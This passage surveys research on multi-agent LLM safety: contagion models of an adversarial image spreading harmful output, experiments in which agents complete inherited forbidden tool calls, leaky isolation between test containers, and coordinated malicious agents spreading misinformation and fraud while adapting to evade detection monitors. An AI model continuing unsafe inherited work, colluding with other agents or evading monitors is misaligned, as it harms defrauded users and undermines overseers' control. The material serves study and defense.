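To measure the effect of an error, the researchers took 500 questions that a group of agents had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and checked whether the group's final answer became wrong. To measure the effect of a correction, they took 500 questions that the group had answered incorrectly and gave one agent the right answer. They repeated both tests with connection patterns ranging from a chain to a complete graph.

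A single agent's error had up to 19% less influence in the chain than in the complete graph. A single agent's correct answer also had more influence in the complete graph, by 10.5%. The influence score gives less weight to agents with many connections, so the difference in how often the final answer changed was probably larger. Groups with a moderate number of connections were the most accurate overall.

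Shen and colleagues suggest giving accurate agents many connections and error-prone agents few. This would help against ordinary mistakes, but it requires knowing which agents are reliable, and a malicious agent may hide its intentions until a critical moment.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), at universities in Hong Kong and Zhuhai, calculated in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* when a group can be both accurate and resistant to false claims. In their example, each of 32 agents has a 65% chance of being right on its own, then takes a majority vote of its answer and its neighbors' answers. For the vote to be right 90% of the time, an agent needs at least 16 neighbors.

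When an agent makes a false claim, its reproduction number is the average number of other agents it misleads. This equals the number of neighbors, times the exposure from each connection (0.12 in the example), times the chance that an exposed agent accepts the claim. If that chance is one third, an agent with 16 neighbors has a reproduction number of 16 × 0.12 × 1/3 = 0.64, so the claim tends to die out. The number stays below one for up to 24 neighbors, so 16 to 24 neighbors satisfy both requirements. If the chance is two thirds, the reproduction number is 1.28 with 16 neighbors, and no topology satisfies both.

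The calculation assumes that every new connection adds exposure. If an agent instead divides a fixed amount of influence among its neighbors, each new connection weakens the others, and the reproduction number stays the same. The first assumption fits a group chat better, because everyone reads the full message.

Niu and colleagues also tested six agents running on xAI's grok-4.3. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability, and each false report from another agent had a stated reliability of 80%. One agent started with a false claim and misled an average of 0.667 neighbors when it had two, 1.333 when it had four and 1.667 when it had five, which is a third of its neighbors in each case. The design largely guaranteed this result, because two of the six private sources were less reliable than 80% and the model followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions. The experiment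 confirms that more connections expose more agents, but it doesn't show how easily an agent would believe a false claim in an ordinary conversation.

The model also leaves out a possible benefit of extra connections. In the model, an agent's chance of accepting a false claim stays the same however many honest neighbors it has. In NetSafe's complete graph, honest neighbors seem to have made the benign agents harder to mislead, at least while there was only one attacker.

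## Unsafe behavior passed on like an infection

Niu and colleagues leave recovery out of their calculation of the reproduction number. An agent that returns to normal after one message has less chance to affect others than one that stays compromised for days, so a fuller model of an outbreak has to account for both infection and recovery.

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, developed a model in Singapore of unsafe behavior spreading between agents like an infection, and Chinese researchers have since reused it. In September 2026, Tencent's Zhuque Lab applied a related model to agents that pass on unsafe plans. In the lab's handoff experiment, agents often finished unsafe work that had already begun.

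### Agents that meet in pairs

Gu and colleagues simulated agents that can read images as well as text. Each agent has an album that normally holds ten images. In each round, the program randomly splits the agents into questioners and answerers and pairs them. The questioner picks an image from its album that suits its planned topic and sends it to the answerer with a question. The answerer replies and saves the image in its own album, so it may later send the image to another agent.

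The attacker places one altered image in an agent's album. The alterations make the agent's search tend to pick this image whatever the topic, and they make agents that see it tend to produce a harmful sentence the attacker chose in advance. The software copies the image exactly, so the attack doesn't fade the way the retold claims did in Men and colleagues' simulated towns. An agent recovers when newer images push the altered one out of its album.

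The mathematical model follows the share of agents that carry the image, written *c*. It has two main probabilities:

- The infection probability, β, is the chance that a questioner with the image passes it to an answerer without it.
- The recovery probability, γ, is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round.

A group of N agents has N/2 conversations per round. A conversation can create a new carrier only if the questioner has the image and the answerer doesn't, which happens with probability c(1 − c). New carriers therefore make up βc(1 − c)/2 of all agents, while recoveries remove γc. The share in the next round is

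c + βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

At the start of an outbreak, almost every agent is uninfected, so 1 − c is close to one and the infected share c changes by about c(β/2 − γ). It grows only if the infection probability β is more than twice the recovery probability γ. Growth stops when new infections and recoveries balance, at c = 1 − 2γ/β.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 agents carry the image, the infection probability is 0.8 and the recovery probability is 0.1. In one round, the 500 conversations create 500 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96 new carriers on average, and one carrier recovers, so the total rises to about 13. It keeps rising until 750 agents carry the image, when 75 agents catch it and 75 recover in each round. If the recovery probability were 0.5, five carriers would recover in the first round, the total would fall to about nine, and the outbreak would die out.

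The same threshold follows from the reproduction number. An early carrier is the questioner in half of its rounds, so on average it infects β/2 agents per round and stays infected for 1/γ rounds. Its reproduction number is therefore β/(2γ), which is 4 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

The factor of two arises because only questioners can infect their partners in this setup, so it is not a general law. If answerers could also infect their partners, an outbreak would grow whenever the infection probability was higher than the recovery probability.

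### The simulated outbreaks

With 256 agents and the altered image in one album, 23% of the agents had produced the harmful sentence at least once by the eighth round. This rose to 94% by the sixteenth round and more than 99% by the twenty-fourth. When Gu and colleagues made the conversations more varied, the image spread a little more slowly but still reached nearly every agent.

In the best-known simulation, almost all of the million agents had produced the harmful sentence before round 32. To save computing time, the researchers started with the image in 1,024 albums instead of one. By their formula, an outbreak from a single album would have taken at least 14 more rounds. The thousandfold change in the starting number makes only a small difference because each carrier creates more carriers. For the same reason, an outbreak among a billion agents would take only about 14 rounds more than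 one among a million if every contact caused infection and no agent recovered.

Smaller albums slowed the spread, since new images pushed out the altered one sooner. In one set of tests, 78% of agents produced the harmful sentence in round 16 with ten images per album, compared with 54% with two. Even with two, the share passed 90% by about round 23. The model's constant recovery rate probably fits this situation poorly, because once carriers are common, many of the newer images an agent receives are copies of the altered one.

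Some outbreaks failed when the researchers allowed only very small changes to the image. In three failures they examined, the image kept passing from album to album, but the agents often stopped producing the exact harmful sentence. Some wrote something similar or added irrelevant text. An experimenter who counted only exact matches could therefore conclude that an outbreak had ended while the image was still spreading.

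These agents were also unusually easy to infect as a group. Most of the simulations ran every agent on the same model, LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, so an image that worked on one agent was likely to work on the others. In another test, half the agents ran on a different model, and nearly all the agents of both kinds became infected, but the researchers had designed the image to work on both models. The agents were also paired at random, so any two could interact directly, unlike in the chains and stars in NetSafe.

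An outbreak dies out if a defense keeps the infection probability at or below twice the recovery probability. Gu and colleagues left open how to achieve this in practice. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026), a study led from Sichuan University, starts from the same threshold and presents a defense in which agents simulate their future conversations.

*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study by institutions in Singapore and Beijing, tested self-forwarding messages designed to block agents' work rather than produce harmful text. The messages stopped between 57% and 98% of agents on average across four models and five topologies.

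### Deviation, contagion and recovery

Tencent's paper starts with agents that seldom misbehave on their own. After reports that OpenAI agents had coordinated through unauthorized message boards, Wu and colleagues wanted to explain how such agents could still fail together. They propose that the outcome depends on three processes:

- **Spontaneous deviation** supplies the first case. An agent working on a legitimate task adopts an unsafe plan that no other agent gave it, such as obtaining restricted answers instead of solving a problem. The paper calls this "accidental mutation".
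- **Contagion** requires both a channel that carries the plan to another agent and a recipient that acts on it.
- **Recovery** occurs when an affected agent recognizes that the plan is unsafe and stops. In the mathematics, an operator who resets or isolates the agent has the same effect, but that doesn't show that the agent corrected itself.

The agent's current session changes but the underlying model stays the same, so one model can follow an unsafe plan in one session and work normally in another. An agent that has recovered can be affected again. Unlike Agent Smith, this account does not require an attacker, although the experiment that tests it uses deliberately constructed unsafe work.

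The first quantity is the chance that at least one agent starts an unsafe plan. If each decision independently has a probability *p* of starting one, the chance over M decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^M. For example, if *p* is 1 in 10,000 and 100 agents make 100 decisions each, there are 10,000 decisions and the chance is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. On average, a group would start one unsafe plan, but some groups would start none and others several.

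This calculation assumes that agents fail independently. But they may share a model and a system prompt, so a situation that misleads one may mislead many. At the same average failure rate, periods with no failures and periods with several at once would then both tend to be more common.

The second quantity is the reproduction number, which is the number of agents an affected agent exposes before it recovers, times the chance that each one adopts the plan. If an affected agent exposes two others and each has a 40% chance of adopting the plan (again, illustrative numbers), the reproduction number is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first agent then affects 0.8 others on average, those affect 0.64, and so on, for an expected total of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first.

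The expected total rises steeply as the reproduction number approaches one. The table keeps two contacts and changes only the invented chance of adoption.

| Chance of adoption | Reproduction number | Expected total from one first case |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 1.7 agents |
| 40% | 0.8 | 5 agents |
| 45% | 0.9 | 10 agents |
| 49% | 0.98 | 50 agents |
| 60% | 1.2 | No limit in an infinitely large population |

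A reproduction number above one makes a large outbreak possible but not certain. If each affected agent had exactly two independent contacts and each contact had a 60% chance of adopting the plan, an outbreak from a single agent would still have a 44% chance of dying out. The first agent might not affect any others, or the agents it affected might not spread the plan further.

Wu and colleagues use the model to argue that preventing first cases is not enough. In the example with 10,000 decisions, the model predicts one first case, leading to five affected agents on average. Halving the chance of deviation would lower the expected total to 2.5 but leave each outbreak as large as before. Halving the chance of adoption from 40% to 20% would lower the expected total to 1.7. Faster recovery would also help, because an affected agent would have fewer contacts before recovering.

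Systems with several models need a more detailed calculation, because an agent running on one model may pass on a plan more easily than an agent running on another. Suppose each affected type A agent affects two type B agents on average, each affected type B agent affects only 0.3 type A agents, and neither type affects its own kind. After two steps, one affected type A agent has led to an average of 0.6 affected type A agents, so the outbreak tends to die out even though each type A agent affects two others. The paper's general formula combines such rates into one reproduction number, here the square root of 0.6, or about 0.77.

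The formula treats each contact as a new agent in an effectively unlimited population. It fits poorly when five agents talk to one another repeatedly, because they soon run out of new agents to affect. Repeated messages might also persuade an agent that resisted the first one. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the reproduction number as something to estimate for each deployed system, but they don't estimate it for any.

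### Taking over unsafe work

Their experiment, *RogueHandoff-20*, measures what an agent does when it inherits an unsafe plan. It has 20 scenarios in areas such as software releases, customer refunds, medical email and the storage of model weights. In each scenario, the agent has one tool to look up the item it is working on, one to look up why a certain action is forbidden, one to carry out that action, and one to resolve the task safely.

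The researchers ran each scenario in three ways:

- In the normal condition, the agent receives a legitimate task.
- In the direct condition, it receives a malicious request.
- In the handoff condition, the same malicious request appears in an earlier part of the conversation. The history then shows an agent looking up the necessary information and calling the forbidden tool, but ends before the tool returns a result. The new agent receives only the message "Continue".

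Wu and colleagues created the histories using a version of Qwen3.8-27B with weakened refusals. They made three attempts per scenario and kept the first that met their requirements, so every agent they tested inherited the same history for a given scenario.

An episode counts as harmful only if the new agent carries out the exact forbidden action, which is checked against a protected log of all tool use. Harmful statements, failed attempts and the unfinished call in the history don't count. This scoring avoids PsySafe's reliance on a language model as judge. All actions took place in isolated simulations with no access to real accounts or systems.

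The table gives results for the four main model routes. A route is a model accessed through a particular provider, and the provider can affect the model's behavior. Each scenario counts for five percentage points.

| Model route | Normal task | Direct request | After handoff | Difference from direct request | Harmful only after handoff | Harmful only after direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
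| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | +5 points | 2 scenarios | 1 scenario |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | +45 points | 9 scenarios | 0 scenarios |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% | +30 points | 7 scenarios | 1 scenario |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% | +35 points | 7 scenarios | 0 scenarios |

All four routes rarely or never caused harm on normal tasks but often did so after a handoff. The Qwen result is weak evidence of contagion because that route had weakened refusals and wrote the histories itself. It carried out 90% of the malicious requests when asked directly. For the other three routes, harm after a handoff ranged from 40% to 85%, an increase of 30 to 45 percentage points over direct requests.

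DeepSeek-V4-Flash carried out the forbidden action in eight scenarios when asked directly and in 17 when it inherited the work. The goal, tools and starting state were the same, so unless the difference was due to chance, it came from how the agent encountered the request. Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests from users can therefore miss many cases in which it would continue harmful work it inherits.

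The researchers ran each condition only once per scenario, so chance variation is a concern. If handoffs made no difference, a split of nine scenarios to none would occur about 0.4% of the time, and seven to none about 1.6% of the time. The seven-to-one split for GLM-5.3-Flash is less convincing, because a split at least that uneven would occur 7% of the time. These calculations don't correct for testing several routes. Only one scenario, about analyzing a scientific experiment, changed from safe to harmful for all three of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the two GLM routes, so which scenarios are dangerous depends heavily on the model.

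Two more routes gave similar results. Their providers didn't accept an unfinished tool call, so the researchers wrote the call out as ordinary text. Harm rose from 60% to 100% on another DeepSeek-V4-Flash route. On a third-party route labeled GPT-5.5, harm was 27.8 percentage points higher after a handoff in the 18 scenarios with results for both conditions. The provider blocked some of the other episodes, and the researchers excluded these instead of counting them as safe.

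The normal condition can't show that spontaneous deviations are rare. Even if an agent causes no harm in 20 tasks, its true rate of harm could plausibly be as high as 13.9%. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 runs with no harm.

### What makes an agent continue

In the handoff condition, unlike the direct one, the malicious request is in the past, someone has already gathered the information, a harmful call is pending, and the latest instruction is to continue. The history also appears as the new agent's own earlier conversation. The agent may finish the work because it trusts whoever began it, or because it tries to stay consistent with what it seems to have done. Only the first explanation would resemble the Engineer's trust in the Architect in MetaGPT, where each document has a known author.

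Wu and colleagues suggest four possible explanations. The agent may assume that someone has already approved the plan. It may favor the next step that fits the history. Accurate results from the earlier searches may make the plan look more trustworthy than it is. Or a complete tool call may influence the agent more than the same intention stated in ordinary text.

To see when a history becomes dangerous, the researchers cut it off after about 25%, 50% or 75% of the earlier agent's output. If a cut fell in the middle of a tool call, they kept the whole call. The table shows how often two of the routes then led to the forbidden action.

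| History kept | GLM-5.3-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| About 25% | 5% | 0% |
| About 50% | 20% | 0% |
| About 75% | 5% | 0% |
| All, including the pending harmful call | 40% | 85% |

Harm didn't steadily increase with more history. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the 22 shortened histories that ended with a complete tool call produced six harmful episodes, while the 38 that ended in the middle of reasoning or text produced none. The researchers conclude that a complete pending action influences the next agent more than a longer but unfinished line of reasoning.

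The evidence only partly supports this conclusion. The forbidden call always comes at the end of the full history, so nearly all the pending calls in the shortened histories must have been earlier, harmless ones, which can't show what a pending harmful call does. The full history does contain a pending harmful call, but it also contains the last quarter of the earlier agent's reasoning, where that agent may settle on its plan. The researchers also didn't assign the type of ending at random.

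DeepSeek-V4-Flash's zeros are not evidence of resistance either. In the 60 episodes with shortened histories, it never resolved a task safely. It ran out of time in 22 and left the task unresolved in 38. The agent may have failed to act at all, which would look like safety if only harm were counted.

Wu and colleagues propose a cleaner test with eight kinds of history, one for each combination of including or leaving out the search results, the plan and the pending action. Adding histories that end in a harmless pending action would show whether agents tend to finish any action that another agent has started. Telling the agent not to perform the action would show whether a new instruction can override the inherited plan. The researchers have not run these tests.

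Even a better estimate of harm after a handoff would not measure the chance of adoption in the infection model, because an agent can adopt an unsafe plan by passing it on without carrying out the forbidden action, and the experiment doesn't count that. It is also unclear how often real agents would receive a history as complete as these, which another model wrote for the experiment. The 40% for GLM-5.3-Flash matches the invented adoption rate in the earlier example by coincidence, and multiplying it by a number of contacts would not give that model's reproduction number.

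The remaining 60% includes refusals, failed attempts and unfinished episodes as well as safe solutions, so it is not a recovery rate either. In the model, an agent recovers when it stops after adopting the plan. Measuring recovery would therefore require following affected agents over time.

### Channels between supposedly separate runs

An unsafe plan can spread only if it reaches another agent. Systems like ChatDev include channels between agents by design. Wu and colleagues looked for unintended channels in software for testing agents. This software often runs many copies of an agent at once on separate tasks, and each copy may work in its own container, a package of software and files partly isolated from the rest of the computer.

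The researchers examined 14 set-ups in 15 public code repositories. They mostly read the code, settings and instructions, but also ran five small tests on their own machines. The table shows six of the set-ups.

| Software | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Runs programming agents | A local test passed information between two containers |
| Harbor | Runs agent tests | Separate networks blocked a direct connection in a local test |
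| SWE-bench Pro | Scores programming work | A local test showed that one attempt could overwrite another's files |
| WebArena with BrowserGym | Tests agents on websites | Shared accounts and data could carry information, though scheduling limits the overlap |
| Inspect | Runs agent tests | Its generated container settings turn off the network |
| τ-bench | Tests customer-service agents | Each attempt received new, separate data in a local test |

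In the clearest example, the mini-SWE-agent test, two containers had separate files but shared a default network. The researchers put three new pieces of text in one container and read all three from the other. When they turned off the second container's network, the transfer failed, but the container could still run programs locally. Separate containers therefore do not guarantee that agents are isolated from each other, and whether they are can depend on one network setting.

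The overwriting problem in SWE-bench Pro is less relevant to contagion. It affects the software that scores the agents' work after they finish, so it could make the results wrong without passing a plan to another agent. Shared websites are a more plausible channel because one agent could leave text there that another reads later, even if the two never run at the same time.

None of these tests involved a language model. In the mini-SWE-agent test, the researchers also supplied the address of the other container. The audit shows that a channel was available, but an agent would still have to find it and use it to share an unsafe plan, and another agent would have to read the plan and act on it. The researchers chose the set-ups deliberately, so the results don't show how common such channels are.

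The handoff experiment and the audit therefore test two requirements for contagion separately. The researchers delivered the unsafe plan to the recipient themselves in the handoff experiment and sent harmless text in the audit. They never let an unsafe plan travel through one of these channels, and they did not track one from the recipient to a third agent.

### Following more than one step

Other studies have observed longer chains, though with attacks designed to spread. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Peking University, followed a self-copying attack for up to five steps between agents in a closed test network. The attack weakened mainly where models had to write out the text themselves. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study involving Anthropic, also tested spread over several steps.

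*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study from outside China, measured a reproduction number in simulations instead of assuming one. Thirty people each had a personal assistant, and the assistants could infect one another only when their users exchanged documents. Early in the outbreaks, each infected assistant infected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. The number later fell below one as fewer uninfected assistants remained.

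Agents varied widely around these averages. In the same simulations, 53% of the infected assistants infected no one else, while the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Each of the three assistants that spread the attack furthest was the one whose documents others read most in its simulation. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and directly or indirectly caused 22 of the 30 infections in its simulation. A model that counts only the time until an assistant recovers would leave this out, because a harmful document can keep spreading after its author has recovered.

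The measured numbers also depend on the researchers' choices. They set up how documents were exchanged so that outbreaks would neither die out at once nor reach every assistant too easily, and an outside service that the attacker controlled kept the harmful text intact between copies. In a separate test, which used another model and no such service, the attack reached the first assistant in 38% of runs and the third assistant in only 12%. Most of the loss occurred because affected assistants left the harmful text out of the documents they wrote.

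## Groups of malicious agents on simulated social platforms

An attacker who controls many agents can do harm without contagion, because the agents can share a malicious goal from the start. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren and colleagues placed 100 such agents among 900 benign ones in simulations of a social network and a shopping site. The malicious groups did more harm without a leader than with one. In a follow-up on financial fraud, giving malicious agents a private way to coordinate more than doubled the number of victims. Both studies measure how well malicious agents work together, and neither shows that these agents turned benign ones malicious.

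### What happens in one time step

Both studies build on a social media simulator that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described in *OASIS*. Jing Shao co-wrote all three papers, so they aren't independent evidence.

The simulation runs in time steps. In the misinformation test, a step goes as follows:

1. The simulator chooses which agents act. Each agent acts in 2% of steps on average, so about 18 benign agents and two malicious ones act at a time.
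2. A recommendation system picks posts for each active agent. It favors recent posts, posts that match the agent's interests and posts from accounts the agent follows.
3. Each agent decides what to do, such as liking, reposting, commenting, writing a post or following someone. Benign agents decide on the basis of their personality, their memory and the posts they see. Malicious agents also see how well their group's posts are doing and what other members have learned.
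4. The simulator updates the posts and accounts, which changes what agents see in later steps.

From time to time, the malicious agents also review how their past actions affected the posts. Each writes down up to five lessons, which the others can read.

In one published example, a malicious agent saw five false stories from its group, none of which had any likes or reposts. It wrote a new post blaming 5G for the coronavirus and followed the account that had posted one of the five stories.

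On the shopping site, the malicious agents were sellers and buyers. The sellers could cut the production cost of their goods and change prices, while the buyers gave good ratings to their partners' products and bad ratings to honest sellers' products. In one example, a malicious buyer gave one star to an honest seller's baby toys, which had an average rating of 4.18.

How far such results apply to people depends on how realistic the simulator is. Yang and colleagues compared it with 198 real cases of stories spreading on Twitter and found an average error of about 30%. Chains of reposts were shorter in the simulation than in reality. In another test, agents responded much as people do to a comment that started with one like, but they followed an initial dislike more than people did. Malicious agents that coordinate dislikes or bad ratings might therefore influence simulated users more than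 real ones.

### With and without a leader

In the leader-directed groups, one malicious agent tracks the group's progress and sends instructions to the currently active members, such as to promote a story that has received little attention. In the leaderless groups, agents recognize one another's posts and decide for themselves whether to support them. These agents still coordinate because they have the same goal and share what they learn.

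The leaderless groups did more harm on all six measures. In the misinformation test, they received more likes, reposts and favorable comments from benign agents. On the shopping site, their sellers had higher sales volume, revenue and profit. Ren and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and show the differences in graphs but don't give their size in numbers. The leaderless groups again did more harm when the agents in the misinformation test ran on Llama 3.1 8B instead of Qwen2.5-7B.

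The researchers think leaderless agents did better because they try a wider range of actions and explore the platform more thoroughly, while agents under a leader begin to behave alike. Poor leadership could also explain the result, and a more capable leader might do better. The leader probably ran on the same small model as the others, and with only about two malicious agents active at a time, it had little chance to organize a joint effort.

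In a similar experiment from outside China, agents got more reposts when they were more organized. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) had ten agents promote a political candidate and a hashtag to 40 ordinary agents. When the ten knew only their shared goal, each of their posts received an average of 0.75 reposts from ordinary agents. The average was 1.02 when the ten also knew who their teammates were, and 1.19 when they held regular discussions and followed a common plan.

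The better-organized groups also wrote slightly more similar posts. Average similarity rose from 0.89 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, yet the posts spread further. This is some evidence against the idea that behaving alike limits a group's reach. However, the researchers ran each version only three times, and the common plan combined suggestions from all ten agents instead of coming from a leader.

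### One malicious agent or a hundred

*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* gives two different accounts of the effect of adding malicious agents. In the introduction, Ren and colleagues describe a "phase transition" in which adding one malicious agent reduces misinformation, while adding more than ten increases it significantly. In the results section, they instead report that likes, comments and reposts rose steadily as the number of malicious agents increased from 1 to 100, with smaller gains toward the upper end. The appendix has no experiment that shows the initial decrease.

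The steady rise is better supported than the decrease. The two accounts can't be reconciled by placing the decrease between zero and one malicious agent, before the reported results begin, because the study counts only reactions to malicious agents' posts. Without any malicious agents, the count would be zero and could not fall.

The researchers also found that many malicious agents, each acting rarely, get more engagement than a single one that acts often. The larger group could get more engagement even without coordinating, because it reaches more feeds. Any two agents in the simulation have a 10% chance of being connected, so one malicious agent is connected to about a tenth of the benign agents, while 100 malicious agents are together connected to nearly all of them.

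### Advance warnings, labels and bans

Ren and colleagues tested three ways for the platform to respond:

- **Advance warnings** told benign agents to be careful. On the social network, this was general advice about checking sources and evidence, and on the shopping site it was a reminder that some sellers are dishonest.
- **Labels** marked every malicious agent's posts as false information, starting halfway through the simulation.
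- **Bans** removed agents that a detector running on GPT-4 judged to be spreading misinformation. The detector summarized each agent's recent posts and comments, then gave a verdict.

Labels worked best. They slowed the spread of misinformation and stopped the dishonest sellers' profits from growing. Bans worked less well than labels but better than advance warnings. General advice also had little effect in the 2026 study of false beliefs.

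The labels had two advantages over a real platform's labels. They were on every malicious post and no benign ones, which the researchers acknowledge is an ideal case. They also included an instruction not to like, share or comment on the post. A language model trained to follow instructions may treat this as an order, whereas a person can easily ignore it.

The detector's average accuracy fell from 94.7% in the second round of checks to 91.3% in the tenth. Only 10% of the agents were malicious at the start, so a detector that cleared everyone would have been 90% accurate. An accuracy of 91.3% means 87 errors per 1,000 agents, which could be malicious agents that the detector missed, benign agents that it wrongly flagged, or a mixture. Recall, the share of malicious agents that the detector catches, is a better measure, and it also declined gradually. The malicious agents adapted their behavior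 to both the labels and the bans.

### Fraud through private messages

In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) added private messages and money transfers to the simulator. In their set-up, a fraud has three stages: a malicious agent attracts a victim's attention with public posts, builds trust in private, and then asks for money.

The researchers took 28 types of fraud from an existing classification, including fake investments, jobs, prizes, debts, charities and romances. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, wrote 2,800 posts, and each simulation started with a selection of them. The main experiment included ten malicious agents and 100 benign agents running on Qwen2.5-32B, and every agent acted in every time step.

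The study has two measures of success. The population rate is the share of benign agents that the group defrauds by the end. The conversation rate is the share of private conversations between malicious and benign agents that end in fraud. A persuasive group that contacts few agents can have a high conversation rate but a low population rate.

The table shows eight of the 16 models that played the malicious agents. The capability scores come from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a Shanghai AI Laboratory risk report that also reuses the collusion simulation. Each score combines tests of skills such as coding, mathematics and reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, scores 0.

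| Malicious agents' model | Capability score | Population rate | Conversation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 41.0% | 60.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 17.0% | 64.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 0.82 | 17.0% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.73 | 11.0% | 45.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.96 | 6.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.87 | 5.0% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 4.0% | 11.1% |
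| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.50 | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that fraud success correlates strongly with general capability, but the correlation between capability score and population rate across all the models is only moderate, at about 0.55. Weak models almost never succeeded, while success varied widely among capable ones. o4-mini had the highest capability score but defrauded only 6% of the benign agents, so capability seems to be necessary but not sufficient for this kind of fraud.

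Refusals were not the main reason capable models differed. Most models rarely refused, even though the fraudulent goal was explicit in their instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the researchers call the most conservative, refused 0.3% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B was the exception and often took no action.

DeepSeek-R1 had a lower conversation rate than either Claude model but more than twice their population rate. The researchers attribute the higher population rate to its agents' public activity, in which they promoted their own scams and one another's. They made 1,548 comments, compared with 193 for GPT-4o's agents. Activity alone was not enough, since Qwen2.5-72B's agents wrote more posts than DeepSeek-R1's (534 against 396) but defrauded almost no one.

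Small differences in these results mean little. The paper gives DeepSeek-V3's population rate against 100 benign agents as 11%, 12% and 15% in different places, each time with a conversation rate of 45.8%. Claude 4 Sonnet's population rate is 17% in one table, but its safety score in another implies 11%. Several models also have a positive population rate and a conversation rate of zero, although the researchers write that the transfers happen in private, so the two measures may not count the same events.

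### What coordination added

The best evidence that coordination matters comes from an experiment with DeepSeek-R1 in which the researchers changed only whether the malicious agents could privately share information and plan together. Allowing this raised the population rate from 17.0% to 41.0% and the conversation rate from 35.0% to 60.2%. Adding malicious agents is a weaker test of coordination because it also changes the number of accounts.

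The channel seems to have helped the malicious agents coordinate. In one example, a lead agent assigned its partners roles, such as a relative or an official, to make the story more believable. No one had appointed a leader, so a hierarchy can develop without one being assigned. Among the benign agents in the researchers' count of private contacts, 41% dealt with at least two malicious agents when the malicious agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, compared with 6% when they ran on DeepSeek-V3.

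In a slide for the International Conference on Learning Representations, Ren and colleagues write that agents can "spontaneously collude" in fraud. "Spontaneously" can only describe how the agents cooperated, because the researchers gave them the fraudulent goal, told them they belonged to a malicious group and let them recognize their partners' posts. On the same slide, the researchers describe the simulation as able to scale to millions of agents, but the largest fraud experiment had 1,100.

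The model behind the benign agents mattered at least as much as coordination. When DeepSeek-V3 agents attacked benign agents running on Qwen2.5-32B, the population rate was 11%. It fell to 4% against Qwen2.5-72B and to 1% when the benign agents also ran on DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1's 41% was therefore measured against a fairly weak model, and the researchers do not report how well its group did against stronger ones.

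The ratio of malicious to benign agents also affected the results. Ten malicious agents defrauded 12.0% of 100 benign agents (12 victims), 7.5% of 200 (15 victims) and 1.4% of 500 (seven victims). The rate fell between 100 and 200 because the population was larger, even though the number of victims rose. With 500 benign agents, the number of victims fell too.

When the researchers increased both groups tenfold, to 100 malicious and 1,000 benign agents, the fraud took longer to spread but reached a similar level by the 100th time step. The population rate was 7.4% after 50 steps, compared with 13.0% in the small simulation, and 16.5% after 100 steps, compared with 18.0%.

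Fraud also rose with conversation length. For DeepSeek-R1, the conversation rate was 10.8% after five rounds of messages and 60.2% after 40. Ren and colleagues suggest that long conversations wear down the victim's caution. However, the rate at 40 rounds equals the overall rate, so these figures look like running totals, which would rise even if the victim were equally cautious in every round.

### Stopping the fraud

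The follow-up tested labels and bans again. Labels appeared halfway through the simulation, on all the malicious agents' posts and in their private conversations. For bans, an agent running on DeepSeek-V3 read each account's public posts and comments, gave the account a risk score, and removed accounts that scored above a threshold. As a third measure, the researchers instructed benign agents to warn others when they noticed or fell for a fraud.

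| Measure | DeepSeek-V3: population rate | DeepSeek-V3: conversation rate | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: population rate | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: conversation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 45.8% | 10.0% | 52.9% |
| Labels | 10.0% | 50.0% | 8.0% | 46.2% |
| Bans | 3.0% | 6.7% | 2.0% | 16.7% |
| Warnings from all benign agents | 2.0% | 12.5% | Not reported | Not reported |

The Claude results are for the model without extended reasoning.

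DeepSeek-V3's conversation rate rose from 45.8% without labels to 50.0% with them, which Ren and colleagues call a "dangerous signal" of adaptation. The evidence for this is thin. The rates would fit 11 successes in 24 conversations without labels and 10 in 20 with them, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

Bans worked better than labels here, the reverse of the result in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*. One likely reason is that a ban also ends an account's private conversations. A label can stop a post from spreading, but a malicious agent that has already gained a victim's trust can keep messaging them privately.

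The monitor caught 74.5% of DeepSeek-V3's malicious agents and removed no benign ones. These figures are more informative than the earlier study's accuracy figures because they separate missed agents from false alarms. In another test, where malicious agents could learn from each round of bans, the monitor's average recall fell from about 90% to about 75%, still without false alarms. One agent escaped detection because it posted mostly about art and charity and only occasionally asked for money.

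Warnings from benign agents were about as effective as bans, and almost as effective when only half the benign agents took part. The researchers interpret this as collective resilience. But being told to report fraud also alerts each agent that fraud exists, which may make it more cautious even if no agent shares a warning. A fair comparison would give the same alert to agents that could not share warnings.

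### Whether benign agents joined in

In the fraud study, a benign agent that falls for a scam loses money but does not start defrauding others. The study's population rate therefore measures how many agents were victims and is not evidence that fraudulent behavior spreads between agents. The rise from 17% to 41% shows that malicious agents do more damage when they cooperate.

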